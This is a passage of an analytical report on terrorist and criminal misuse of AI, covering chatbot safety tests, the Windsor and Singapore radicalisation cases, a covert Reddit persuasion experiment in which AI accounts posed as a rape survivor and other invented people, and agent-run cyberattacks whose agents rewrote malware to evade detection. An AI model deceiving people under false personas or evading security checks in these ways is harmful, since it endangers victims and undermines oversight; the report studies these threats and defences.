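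An October 2026 update covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests, some of which stated openly that the user was a terrorist. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This strict standard makes sense for a safety test, since one good answer may be all an attacker needs, but it means the October figure cannot show whether models had become better or worse since July.

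The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to set up accounts for supposed 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and put 18 scenarios involving violent attacks to ten popular chatbots. The chatbots helped in about 75 percent of responses and discouraged the user in 12 percent. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that there were more than 700 responses in total and that eight of the ten chatbots assisted in planning attacks. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, which describes a newer benchmark that borrows from this test, notes that human annotators classified the responses and experts checked the method.

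The 75 percent is much higher than Tech Against Terrorism's one-third, but the two figures measure different things. Tech Against Terrorism did not count help that was easy to find with a web search. The Center for Countering Digital Hate was more interested in how a chatbot treats a child who appears to be planning violence. Giving such a child even ordinary information is a failure, because a responsible adult would not look up a school's address for them, although the address is public.

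The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring produced feasible attack plans from existing information in hours rather than weeks or months.

These tests partly answer the companies' objection to Juelich's study, because they show that models still gave harmful help in 2026, after the period her interviewees described. But the testers were professionals who knew what a useful answer looked like, and nobody carried out the plans. Graders can judge whether instructions are accurate and specific, but it is much harder to judge whether someone with little money, no training and a good chance of being caught could follow them.

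### How much AI adds

In May 2026, two months before Juelich's report, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argued in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* that the danger was often overstated. They used affordance theory, which concerns what a tool allows its users to do, including things its designers never intended. They concluded that generative AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient, easier to take up and larger in scale, but found limited evidence that it significantly improved terrorists' operational capability or changed the nature of terrorism.

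In their CSIS brief of July 2026, Byman and Subrahmanian also expect AI to have a more limited effect than pessimists fear, because terrorist groups usually prefer methods that already work. They accept that terrorists can innovate, as in the attacks of 11 September 2001, which combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism, in a new way.

Others think this underestimates how much a lack of skill has protected people. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. Planning such an attack takes expertise, and an AI model can supply some of it. Some of Juelich's interviewees did express openness to mass-casualty weapons.

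Juelich's study supports the sceptics more than its headlines suggest. Boko Haram's use of AI remained conventional, and she neither measured how much AI improved the group's capabilities nor claimed that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. The advice on captured weapons is an example of what the sceptics call efficiency, because members could already get it from other jihadists, only more slowly. Byman and Subrahmanian would also expect a group to use a new tool to get more out of familiar weapons.

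But efficiency matters a lot in a war. A faction that learns to maintain a captured weapon in a day can use it in attacks that would otherwise have taken place without it. It does not help the people under attack that the group could eventually have learned the same thing from a visiting trainer. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "capability" means. There is little evidence that AI has added much in the way of new kinds of attack. But the interviews suggest a real gain in how often and how effectively a group can carry out the attacks it already knows, though they do not show how large that gain was.

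The explosives are harder for sceptics to dismiss. Several former members said that AI had helped make the group's bombs more powerful, which would be a clear increase in capability. It is hard to tell whether AI was the cause, because the operatives who taught commanders to use chatbots came through the same networks that had long carried knowledge of weapons, drones and tactics. If the bombs improved after a visit, the visitors' own knowledge may have contributed more than the chatbot. It is also hard to confirm that AI taught the group to attack with smaller, better coordinated units, which the group might have learned from its heavy losses anyway.

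Al-Shabaab, the jihadist group in Somalia, seems to be behind Boko Haram in adopting AI, says Tricia Bacon, a terrorism researcher at American University who had recently visited Mogadishu, in the podcast by Byman and colleagues. Frequent American air strikes discourage its members from using phones and the internet, and the group is already busy learning to use drones. The Somali government has used AI with cameras across the capital to track vehicles, which has made car bombings much harder. Bacon warns that governments tend to also use such systems against their political opponents. Her account suggests that how much AI helps a terrorist group depends partly on how its enemies use AI, which tests of chatbots cannot measure.

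People acting alone may gain more from AI assistants than an organised group does. ISWAP's commanders could ask Islamic State trainers, whereas a teenager acting alone usually has nobody to ask. ICCT counts at least eleven plots since the start of 2025 in which European and North American extremists used generative AI. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 public cases worldwide in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", and links them to more than 70 deaths. That count includes mass violence that was not terrorism, and it does not show that the victims would have survived if the attackers had not used AI. Some attackers might have done the same with a search engine, but others may have turned a fantasy into a plan only because an AI assistant kept answering their questions.

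Researchers could get better evidence by giving volunteers a difficult but harmless task, such as repairing an unfamiliar machine, and letting half use a chatbot and the rest an ordinary search engine. This would measure how much AI helps beginners with practical work, which grading written answers cannot do. Investigators could also compare armed groups' units that had AI training with similar units that did not, before and after the trainers arrived. Without such studies, neither side can say how many attacks or deaths AI has added. However, the sceptics' claim that there is little evidence of operational use is much weaker than it was in May.

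### Testing for terrorism before release

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the companies take chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats seriously but do much less about conventional attacks. They have hired specialists in those four kinds of threat, discuss them repeatedly in their risk reports and give grants to organisations that work on them. Yet terrorists' explosives have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack, and terrorists have never carried out a nuclear or radiological attack.

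The companies have a reason to test for unconventional weapons first. A successful biological attack could kill far more people than any bomb, so even a small reduction in its probability may be worth a lot. But this does not justify neglecting the weapons that terrorists actually use. The security reviews that Western governments want before a model's release have a similar gap. According to Tech Against Terrorism, they mainly cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

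Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to treat terrorist misuse as a category of its own, test for it before release and train models to refuse more than the most recognisable threats. It also wants them to measure how serious a model's help is, not just how often the model refuses, since one precise answer may matter more than ten vague ones. The organisation has some stake in the proposal, because it has offered to help developers build its list of misuses into their tests, but the gap it describes is real.

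Juelich also wants companies to test their safeguards against trained groups that share methods and keep trying, because Boko Haram's users had teachers, colleagues and time. Many tests imitate an isolated person who asks a question and gives up if the model refuses. Juelich asks governments, companies and researchers to share evidence sooner, too. Platforms already share hashes of terrorist videos, but sharing evidence about users is more delicate because a conversation can reveal much more about an innocent person than a hash of a known video does.

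A good test also needs harmless questions. Every prompt in Tech Against Terrorism's first benchmark was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. Such a model would be useless to a mine-clearance worker, a historian of the Troubles or a farmer with a question about fertiliser. Very few users are terrorists, so even a small rise in wrongful refusals would mostly affect people like these. To show that they had made a model safer and not just less helpful, developers would need to publish both how often it answers harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones.

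Refusal training offers little protection once someone has removed it from an open model. Tech Against Terrorism asks governments to track the circulation of altered versions and prepare for their use, but it does not want to ban open models. Developers could also try to remove the safeguards from their own models before release, and withhold a highly capable model if this proved easy, since nobody can recall the copies afterward.

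A U.S. bill sponsored by Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year the threat from terrorist groups that use generative AI. It would not require companies to test or change their models. The assessments would be useful mainly for bringing together what agencies know from investigations and intelligence, which outside researchers rarely see. The department could, for example, establish whether other Islamic State affiliates had received the same training as ISWAP, as Juelich suspects.

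The House of Representatives passed the bill in November 2025. It was still in a Senate committee, without a vote, when MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe* reported on it in 2026. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

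## AI agents as recruiters for extremist groups

Extremist recruiters try to persuade people who may never have considered violence, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for help with an attack is at least considering it already. Recruiters have to find someone receptive, start a conversation and keep it going for weeks or months, and most of their attempts fail. An AI agent could in principle do this with far more people than a human recruiter could.

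There appears to be no documented case of an extremist group using an agent this way. In the closest cases, people turned to a chatbot on their own, and the chatbot played a smaller part than some accounts suggest.

### The Windsor and Singapore cases

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. He wanted to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which troops under British command shot hundreds of unarmed Indians.

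Chail had been confiding for three weeks in "Sarai", a companion he had created on Replika, an app that lets people design a chatbot partner or friend. He exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. Some replies encouraged him. When he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right. Other replies discouraged him, as when he wrote that he would probably die and it told him that his purpose was to live.

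Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he started using the chatbot. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge found that he had thought of it earlier in 2021, before he became mentally ill. He had applied for military and police jobs, partly to get close to the royal family, and had looked for a gun on the dark web. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

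The chatbot may still have strengthened Chail's resolve. Dr Brown, a psychiatrist who treated him, thought that loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to give. Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, thought its supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions. The two psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, which makes their agreement about the chatbot somewhat more persuasive. But the judge made no finding that the chatbot had caused the offences.

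The chatbot may also have helped to stop the attack. Chail told the police that he gave himself up after remembering its reply that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted that Chail had abandoned the plan for this reason. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital. An app designed to be supportive could easily have produced both the replies that encouraged Chail and the one that discouraged him, whereas a recruiter would want an agent that only encouraged violence.

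In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Kenneth Yeo Yaoren cites the cases of Chail and two teenagers in Singapore. He says Singapore detained the teenagers in 2024 after they had talked extensively with chatbots and pledged allegiance to Islamic State. He concludes that the chatbots amplified beliefs all three already held. Singapore's accounts of what seem to be the same teenagers describe a smaller role for the chatbots.

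One was a 17-year-old boy who planned to stab non-Muslim men near a community centre. The Internal Security Department's *Issuance of Order of Detention under the Internal Security Act* (2024) attributed his radicalisation to foreign preachers and pro-Islamic State material online, and did not mention a chatbot. The department's *Singapore Terrorism Threat Assessment Report 2025* (2025) disclosed that he had used one to write his pledge and a call to arms. He had already supported Islamic State for months when he used it, so the chatbot seems to have mainly helped him write.

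The other was a girl who made her pledge to what officials call "an ISIS chatbot" in July 2023. According to the Internal Security Department's *Issuance of Orders under Internal Security Act (ISA)* (2025), propaganda had already won her over within weeks. She wanted to marry a fighter and had learned that she had to pledge allegiance first. In 2025, when she was 15, the authorities gave her a restriction order, which limits travel and internet use, rather than detaining her. They have not explained who built the chatbot or how it worked. It could have been a language model, or a simple script like the ones Islamic State's supporters ran on Telegram. If supporters built it, it is perhaps the nearest thing to an automated recruiter in these cases, although it only accepted a pledge she had already decided to make.

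In May 2026 Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told parliament that language models can speed up radicalisation by validating a person's beliefs. This is plausible, but neither example he gave, in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Risk of self-radicalisation among vulnerable individuals* (2026), illustrates this. One was the boy's pledge, and the other was a far-right supporter who had asked a chatbot about making ammunition and 3D-printing guns. Singapore detained three more teenagers between April and June 2026. The Internal Security Department's *Issuance of Orders of Detention under the Internal Security Act (ISA)* (2026) traces their radicalisation to more familiar sources, including social media, online groups and, for one boy, games that recreated school shootings.

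### What an "agentic proselytiser" would need

Yeo is concerned about what he calls an "agentic proselytiser", an AI agent that would look for vulnerable people, befriend them under a false identity and lead them into a private extremist community. He accepts that there is no evidence of anyone using chatbots to radicalise people in an organised way.

Yeo compares AI agents with human recruiters such as Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State who went to Syria and recruited sympathisers through Facebook and Telegram in 2015 and 2016. Wanndy was informal and attentive, and followers trusted him. His influence reportedly helped to radicalise people involved in an attack on a bar in Selangor, Malaysia, in June 2016. But this kind of recruitment takes a lot of work, and a group has a limited number of recruiters like him. Yeo expects agents to let recruiters reach more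 people and leave the routine conversations to software, but he does not expect them to change how people become radicalised.

The argument depends on AI being able to persuade people, find those who are susceptible, make first contact through convincing false personas, and keep up many relationships at once. Yeo regards persuasion as already demonstrated and first contact as the main remaining obstacle. The evidence is strongest for persuasion, but the most realistic test of it did not involve extremism and caused a scandal.

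### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on unwitting users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite strangers to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta".

The researchers used AI-powered accounts to comment on 1,061 posts. According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they assigned each post at random to one of three methods. In the generic version, the AI models received only the post. In the personalised version, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had inferred from the poster's earlier Reddit activity. The third version used a model trained on comments that had won deltas, to match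 the forum's style. In all three, the system wrote 16 possible replies and an AI judge chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

Personalised comments won a delta 18 percent of the time, generic ones 17 percent, and comments in the forum's own style 9 percent. Even the lowest of these rates was three times the 3 percent that human commenters achieved. The personalised comments had a higher success rate than about 98 percent of the forum's most experienced persuaders.

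These figures probably overstate the bots' persuasiveness somewhat. The researchers dropped the posts that had since been deleted, more than half of the total, which left 478. If people were more likely to delete a post after a weak discussion, the remaining posts would make the bots look better than they were. The system also used the best of 16 attempts, while the human comments it was compared with may have taken a minute to write. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments overall, or just under 8 percent, which is still more than double the human rate.

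Some of the bots' success may also have come from lying. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A reader who defers to a survivor's testimony may not find the argument itself convincing. The results are still worrying because extremist recruiters would also lie about who they are.

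The draft reports that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Some may have suspected it and kept quiet. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, Reddit's spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, which means they hid the accounts' posts from others without telling the owners.

The forum's moderators told members about the experiment in late April 2025, objecting that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent and broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators pointed out that they had often helped researchers who asked first, and that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded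 copy of the forum without involving unwitting people.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on members believing they are arguing with people. The university at first defended the project, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. But Retraction Watch later found that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action. The university then announced that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who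 Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### Changing an opinion and recruiting someone to violence

Larger experiments, with people who had agreed to take part, also find that AI can persuade. Hackenburg and Tappin tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better prompting increased persuasiveness by up to 27 percent. Personalisation and larger models made less difference. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the persuasive chatbots worked mainly by overwhelming people with factual claims, some of them made up.

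Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that AI-written messages shifted people's attitudes, but tailoring the message or letting people discuss it with the AI worked little better than one generic message. The personalised and generic comments on Reddit were also almost equally successful. These results count against Yeo's expectation that personalised conversation will be an agent's great advantage. If one generic message works nearly as well, a recruiter could post it publicly and would gain much less from using an agent.

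But these experiments tested arguments about politics, while recruiters also offer friendship, status and a sense of purpose. Joining a violent group may mean lying to family, going to prison or dying, whereas people risk nothing by awarding a delta or changing a survey answer. People on r/ChangeMyView had also asked strangers to challenge their views, which few potential recruits do. No ethical experiment could test whether an AI can talk people into violence, so researchers cannot convert the persuasion figures into a recruitment rate.

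Singapore's cases suggest that amateurs who share extremist propaganda recruit very few people. The 17-year-old boy shared Islamic State material to convert his followers, the girl shared it with schoolmates, and a 56-year-old housewife ran several social media groups supporting militants. The Internal Security Department reported that none of them radicalised anyone. These are only the people the authorities caught, and a skilled recruiter such as Wanndy did better.

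A low success rate matters less if conversations cost almost nothing. Suppose an agent talked to 100,000 people and one in 50,000 attacked somebody as a result. That would add two attackers, though no survey would detect an effect that small. But the other 99,998 people could also report the account, so operating at this scale would make the recruiter much easier to catch.

### Finding people and keeping their attention

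There is little evidence that AI can find people susceptible to recruitment. The Zurich system could guess a person's age and politics from old comments, but many people are young, angry and lonely, and very few of them would join a violent group. Most people a recruiter's agent picked out would therefore be unsuitable, and any of them might complain.

Recruiters may not need an agent for this, because people who are already interested often find extremists themselves. The girl in Singapore first came across propaganda on social media, and the platform's algorithm then recommended more of it, along with users who supported Islamic State.

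The Reddit experiment is better evidence that bots can use false personas. Its accounts collected more than 10,000 "karma" points, Reddit's measure of reputation, under invented identities. But they replied to people who had asked for replies, and people would probably be more suspicious of a private message from a stranger. The researchers also supervised the accounts, so the experiment did not show that an agent could set up and run such accounts by itself.

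Chail's 5,000 messages show that a chatbot can hold a lonely person's attention for weeks, and a commercial service can do this for many customers at once. But Chail had sought out his companion and designed it himself. There is little evidence on whether an agent could build the same attachment with someone it had approached, or hide its purpose throughout a long friendship. AI translation also removes the language limits human recruiters face. Yeo describes how Aman Abdurrahman, an Indonesian extremist, built his reputation by translating jihadist works from Arabic while in prison. Software could now do that work in minutes.

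### Banning first contact and false personas

Yeo wants to stop agents at first contact. He proposes that governments ban AI agents from approaching people unsolicited and from creating and running synthetic personas on the open web. Platforms would link accounts to real people and get better at finding fake ones. Developers would prevent their agents from opening social media accounts, sending unsolicited messages or impersonating humans.

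The ban on first contact would also apply to benign uses. The residents' association whose agent found neighbours' addresses in old correspondence and invited them to a meeting would be breaking the law. A charity whose agent offered help to people who posted about suicide, or tried to talk people out of extremism, might be breaking it too. A narrower rule could let an agent draft a first message if a person approved and sent it. Approving and sending each message would be a small nuisance for the association but a large one for a recruiter who wanted to contact 100,000 people.

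Prohibiting an AI from claiming to be a real human to people who do not know otherwise would be more sensible than banning all synthetic personas. A full ban would also apply to fictional characters in games and customer service bots with human names. The narrower rule would still have covered the AI that posed as a rape survivor on Reddit. Police who use false personas to investigate recruiters would need an exemption.

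Linking accounts to people would have the most serious drawbacks. Real survivors of rape discuss it under pseudonyms because they do not want their families or attackers to find them. Dissidents and people trying to leave extremist groups have similar reasons. A platform that held everyone's identity could leak it or be forced to give it to a government. Technical schemes might confirm that an account belongs to a person without revealing which one, but they would not stop that person from handing the account to a bot, as Islamic State's supporters did on Twitter.

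All of these rules are hard to enforce. A ban on unsolicited messages will not deter a terrorist recruiter, who is already committing a serious crime. Providers' restrictions would not cover downloaded models. Reddit and the forum already had rules against impersonation and AI-generated comments, but university researchers broke them for four months despite the risk to their careers.

The best argument for a ban is that legitimate companies would stop sending agents to strangers. Platforms could then treat any account that behaved like an agent as suspicious, and would have fewer harmless bots to sort through. Whether this is worth losing the harmless uses depends on how well platforms can recognise agents.

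### Laws that require bots to identify themselves

Existing laws are more modest and mostly require disclosure. California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, prohibits misleading people in the state into thinking a bot is human in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. The law covers only online platforms with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States. It does not cover an extremist recruiter who is neither selling anything nor seeking votes, and it probably did not cover most of what the Zurich bots did.

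Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader, as it is not limited to sales or elections. It requires developers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It exempts some systems that the law authorises to detect and investigate crime. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty, so there has been little time to see how authorities will enforce it.

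Disclosure would make a recruiter's agent less useful, because it could no longer pass as a sympathetic friend. But a recruiter can ignore the duty to disclose, and some people will become attached to an agent even when they know it is a program. Chail asked Sarai whether it loved him only because of its programming, and the chatbot replied that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real, and he went on believing that they would be together after his death.

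## Cyberattacks carried out largely by AI agents

AI agents have gone much further in hacking than in recruitment. Breaking into a computer network does not require winning a stranger's trust, and the work is done entirely on computers, much of it repetitive. The people behind the best-documented cases were spies, criminals and a political activist rather than terrorists.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

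In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

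Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A person chose the target. The agent surveyed the target's network, looked for weaknesses and reported its findings, and a person decided whether to break in. Once inside, the agent collected logins, and a person decided whether it could use them to go further. The agent then sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, and a person made the final decision about what to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

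The estimate covers only running the attacks. People first had to build the software that directed the agent. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have needed about ten people without the agent. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent lets skilled people attack more targets, but not much evidence of what unskilled people could do.

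The agent also made things up, reporting logins that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They may also help explain why most of the attempted break-ins failed, as Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, suggests in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025).

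According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Anthropic's Logan Graham testified to Congress in December 2025 that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. An automated system flagged the activity, and people began investigating immediately. Over the next ten days they banned accounts as they found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. Up to three and a half weeks may have passed between the first attack and the last ban, which is a long time when an agent can find and exploit a weakness in hours. When asked why detection took two weeks, Graham said the group had put a lot of resources into hiding what it was doing.

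### The dispute over the evidence

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Anthropic's report contained no "indicators of compromise", which are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Investigators usually publish these, and Murray pointed out that without them, other organisations could not check whether the same group had attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the techniques were all off the shelf and that existing products could already detect them. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

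Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign, but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had actually sped up or how often people had to intervene. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly.

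Klein's reply shows that some defenders got useful information, but it doesn't help a company that has no such agreement. The 80 to 90 percent figure also remains unverified, because Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of the requests, and outsiders do not have the records. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, which is strong evidence that nobody was typing each one. But ordinary hacking scripts are fast too, so speed alone cannot show how much of the work required AI.

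Beaumont's point about familiar techniques is less damaging, because Anthropic itself said that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Anthropic's main claim was that AI did most of the work.

As more cases of cyberattacks carried out largely by AI agents have emerged, it has become harder to doubt that attackers can get models to do things nobody else can. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, had expressed that doubt, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

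### An extortionist and an activist

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published three months before the company disclosed the espionage campaign, describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threatened to publish it. It says this one person may have attacked at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

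The criminal gave the agent standing instructions, but the agent helped decide how to enter each network and which data to steal. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the threats. Anthropic says that people directed this operation much more closely than the Chinese one. Yet the criminal let the agent make many of the important judgements, while the spies made the final choice of what to steal. How often a person steps in therefore doesn't reliably show how much they have delegated.

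Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by 2026 the Chinese group's methods had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. The most similar later case was a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. People chose the targets, and AI agents did much of the remaining work. When security products detected the group's malicious software, the agents rewrote it until the products no longer recognised it. A list of known malicious programs can therefore miss altered versions, just as a database of known propaganda videos can.

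The evidence is better for this campaign than for the Chinese one. Anthropic named the malicious programs and published indicators, and Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods in July 2026.

A smaller case from spring 2026 is more relevant to terrorism. A single French-speaking "hacktivist", someone who hacks for a political cause, targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

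The hacktivist then used Claude to build a search engine for the stolen data and older leaks, which together had tens of millions of entries. It went online anonymously on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Anthropic does not report that anyone used it to find and attack a person, but a violent group could easily use such a tool for that.

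### Islamic State's hackers and the need for skill

Islamic State's supporters had tried something similar a decade earlier. From January 2015, groups calling themselves the Islamic State Hacking Division and later the United Cyber Caliphate defaced websites and published "kill lists" with the personal details of American military personnel. Islamic State's leaders probably had no direct control over them, and they are now largely inactive, according to ADL's *Islamic State Hacking Division (ISHD)/ United Cyber Caliphate*. In 2016, around the time that several groups merged to form the United Cyber Caliphate, the intelligence firm Flashpoint found the hackers weak, underfunded and poorly organised, according to SecurityWeek's *ISIS Cyber Capabilities Weak, Poorly Organized*.

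Islamic State's kill lists often required little hacking. Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined the group in Syria, compiled an early one of about 100 names from social media, public records and paid search services. For a longer list he relied on an outsider, Ardit Ferizi, a Kosovar computer science student in Malaysia. In June 2015 Ferizi broke into an American company's customer records and picked out 1,351 government and military staff. Hussain published their details in August. Within weeks the United States had killed Hussain and Malaysian police had arrested Ferizi.

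A group that depends on one or two skilled people can lose most of its ability when it loses them. An AI agent could make such people less necessary. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and that its hacktivist, extortion and espionage cases would once have needed teams of skilled people.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28 (0 means no relationship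 and 1 a perfect one).

But these scores measure how worrying the misuse was, not whether it worked, so they don't show that beginners succeed as often as experts. Guru and colleagues also accept that better detection may account for some of the increase. Most users were still preparing for attacks rather than letting an agent carry them out. About 69 percent used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software, while only 6.5 percent used it to move through a network they had already entered.

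The hacktivist case also does not show that skill has become unnecessary. Anthropic presents it as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious threats, but it does not establish what this person could have done without AI. Someone who knows nothing about networks would find it harder to notice when an agent had invented a result. But anyone can now download software that does much of what the Chinese group's custom system did. This removes part of what Klein called the hardest step, so the skill required has probably fallen a lot since 2025, though not to zero.

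A lack of skill is also not the only thing that has held terrorists back. They want to frighten people, usually through violence, whereas most of the attackers in these cases stole data. Perhaps the closest any of them came to a physical effect was at an energy company, where criminals claimed they could control the current of electric car chargers in customers' homes. Byman and Subrahmanian's argument that terrorists prefer proven weapons applies here too, since a gun kills more reliably than a cyberattack.

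Terrorists could more plausibly copy the extortionist and the hacktivist. Extortion could pay for conventional attacks, and a searchable database would be a much more useful kill list than those Hussain published. Neither tactic would require a group to change its aims or give up its usual weapons. This is still a forecast, because Anthropic describes those behind its 2026 cyber cases as suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals.

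### What a provider can monitor

A malicious user of a commercial agent has to send every request through the provider's computers. The provider can first check where the account connects from, how the account is paid for, how fast it sends requests and whether it shares infrastructure with accounts the provider has already banned. These signals help the provider choose which accounts to examine, but they prove little alone, because a company testing its own defences may send requests as quickly as a spy does.

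The provider can also check what the user and the model write. Anthropic does this with classifiers and with rules that search for patterns investigators already know. It also uses probes to check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. On its most capable models, it automatically blocks some requests, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft, according to Guru and colleagues. Security professionals can apply for verified access to do work that would otherwise look suspicious. Without this access, many of the false positives would be people trying to find and fix weaknesses.

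Human investigators then examine the account's activity as a whole. Checking whether a login works is a normal part of many people's jobs, and it may take days of activity to reveal that someone is attacking a network. In the Chinese case, the investigators used Claude to help analyse the enormous amount of data. (Providers also have people review conversations about violence, where the choice is often whether to call the police.)

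If the investigators find an attack, they can ban the account and others linked to it, warn the victims and inform the authorities. They can also share indicators with other companies, because an attacker who loses access to Claude may move to another provider. After the extortion case, Anthropic began developing a classifier for that kind of attack, which should make future attempts easier to catch.

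These measures work better against some attackers than others. The hacktivist operated for a month with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate users. Bans can also be short-lived. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days.

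A ban also can't undo what the user has already made. Anthropic banned a weapons-engineering cell in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, without Claude.

### Models on an attacker's own machines

This monitoring is not possible when attackers run an open model on their own computers. The developer cannot see their requests and has no account to ban, and the model may not refuse those requests if someone has removed its safety training.

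Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. Its cases therefore all come from attackers who chose a closely monitored product and got caught. They may be less careful than attackers who avoid such products, or they may have wanted the best tool. Nobody can estimate from the 832 banned accounts how many attacks rely on models that no provider monitors.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would have been wiser to build something private than to use Claude. She suggested that the group might have wanted Anthropic to notice, as a message to Washington. The group may also have used Claude because it was better than the models they could run themselves. In that case, monitoring by providers will become less valuable if open models catch up with commercial ones. Some users already use both kinds of model. A China-based military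 researcher whom Anthropic banned had also been running a model on an internal network.

A terrorist group has good reasons to want a private model. With one, for example, Boko Haram would not have had its accounts suspended. But running a capable model takes expensive computers and technical expertise, and former Boko Haram members said such expertise was scarce. For a group like that, a commercial chatbot will probably remain the easier option for some time.

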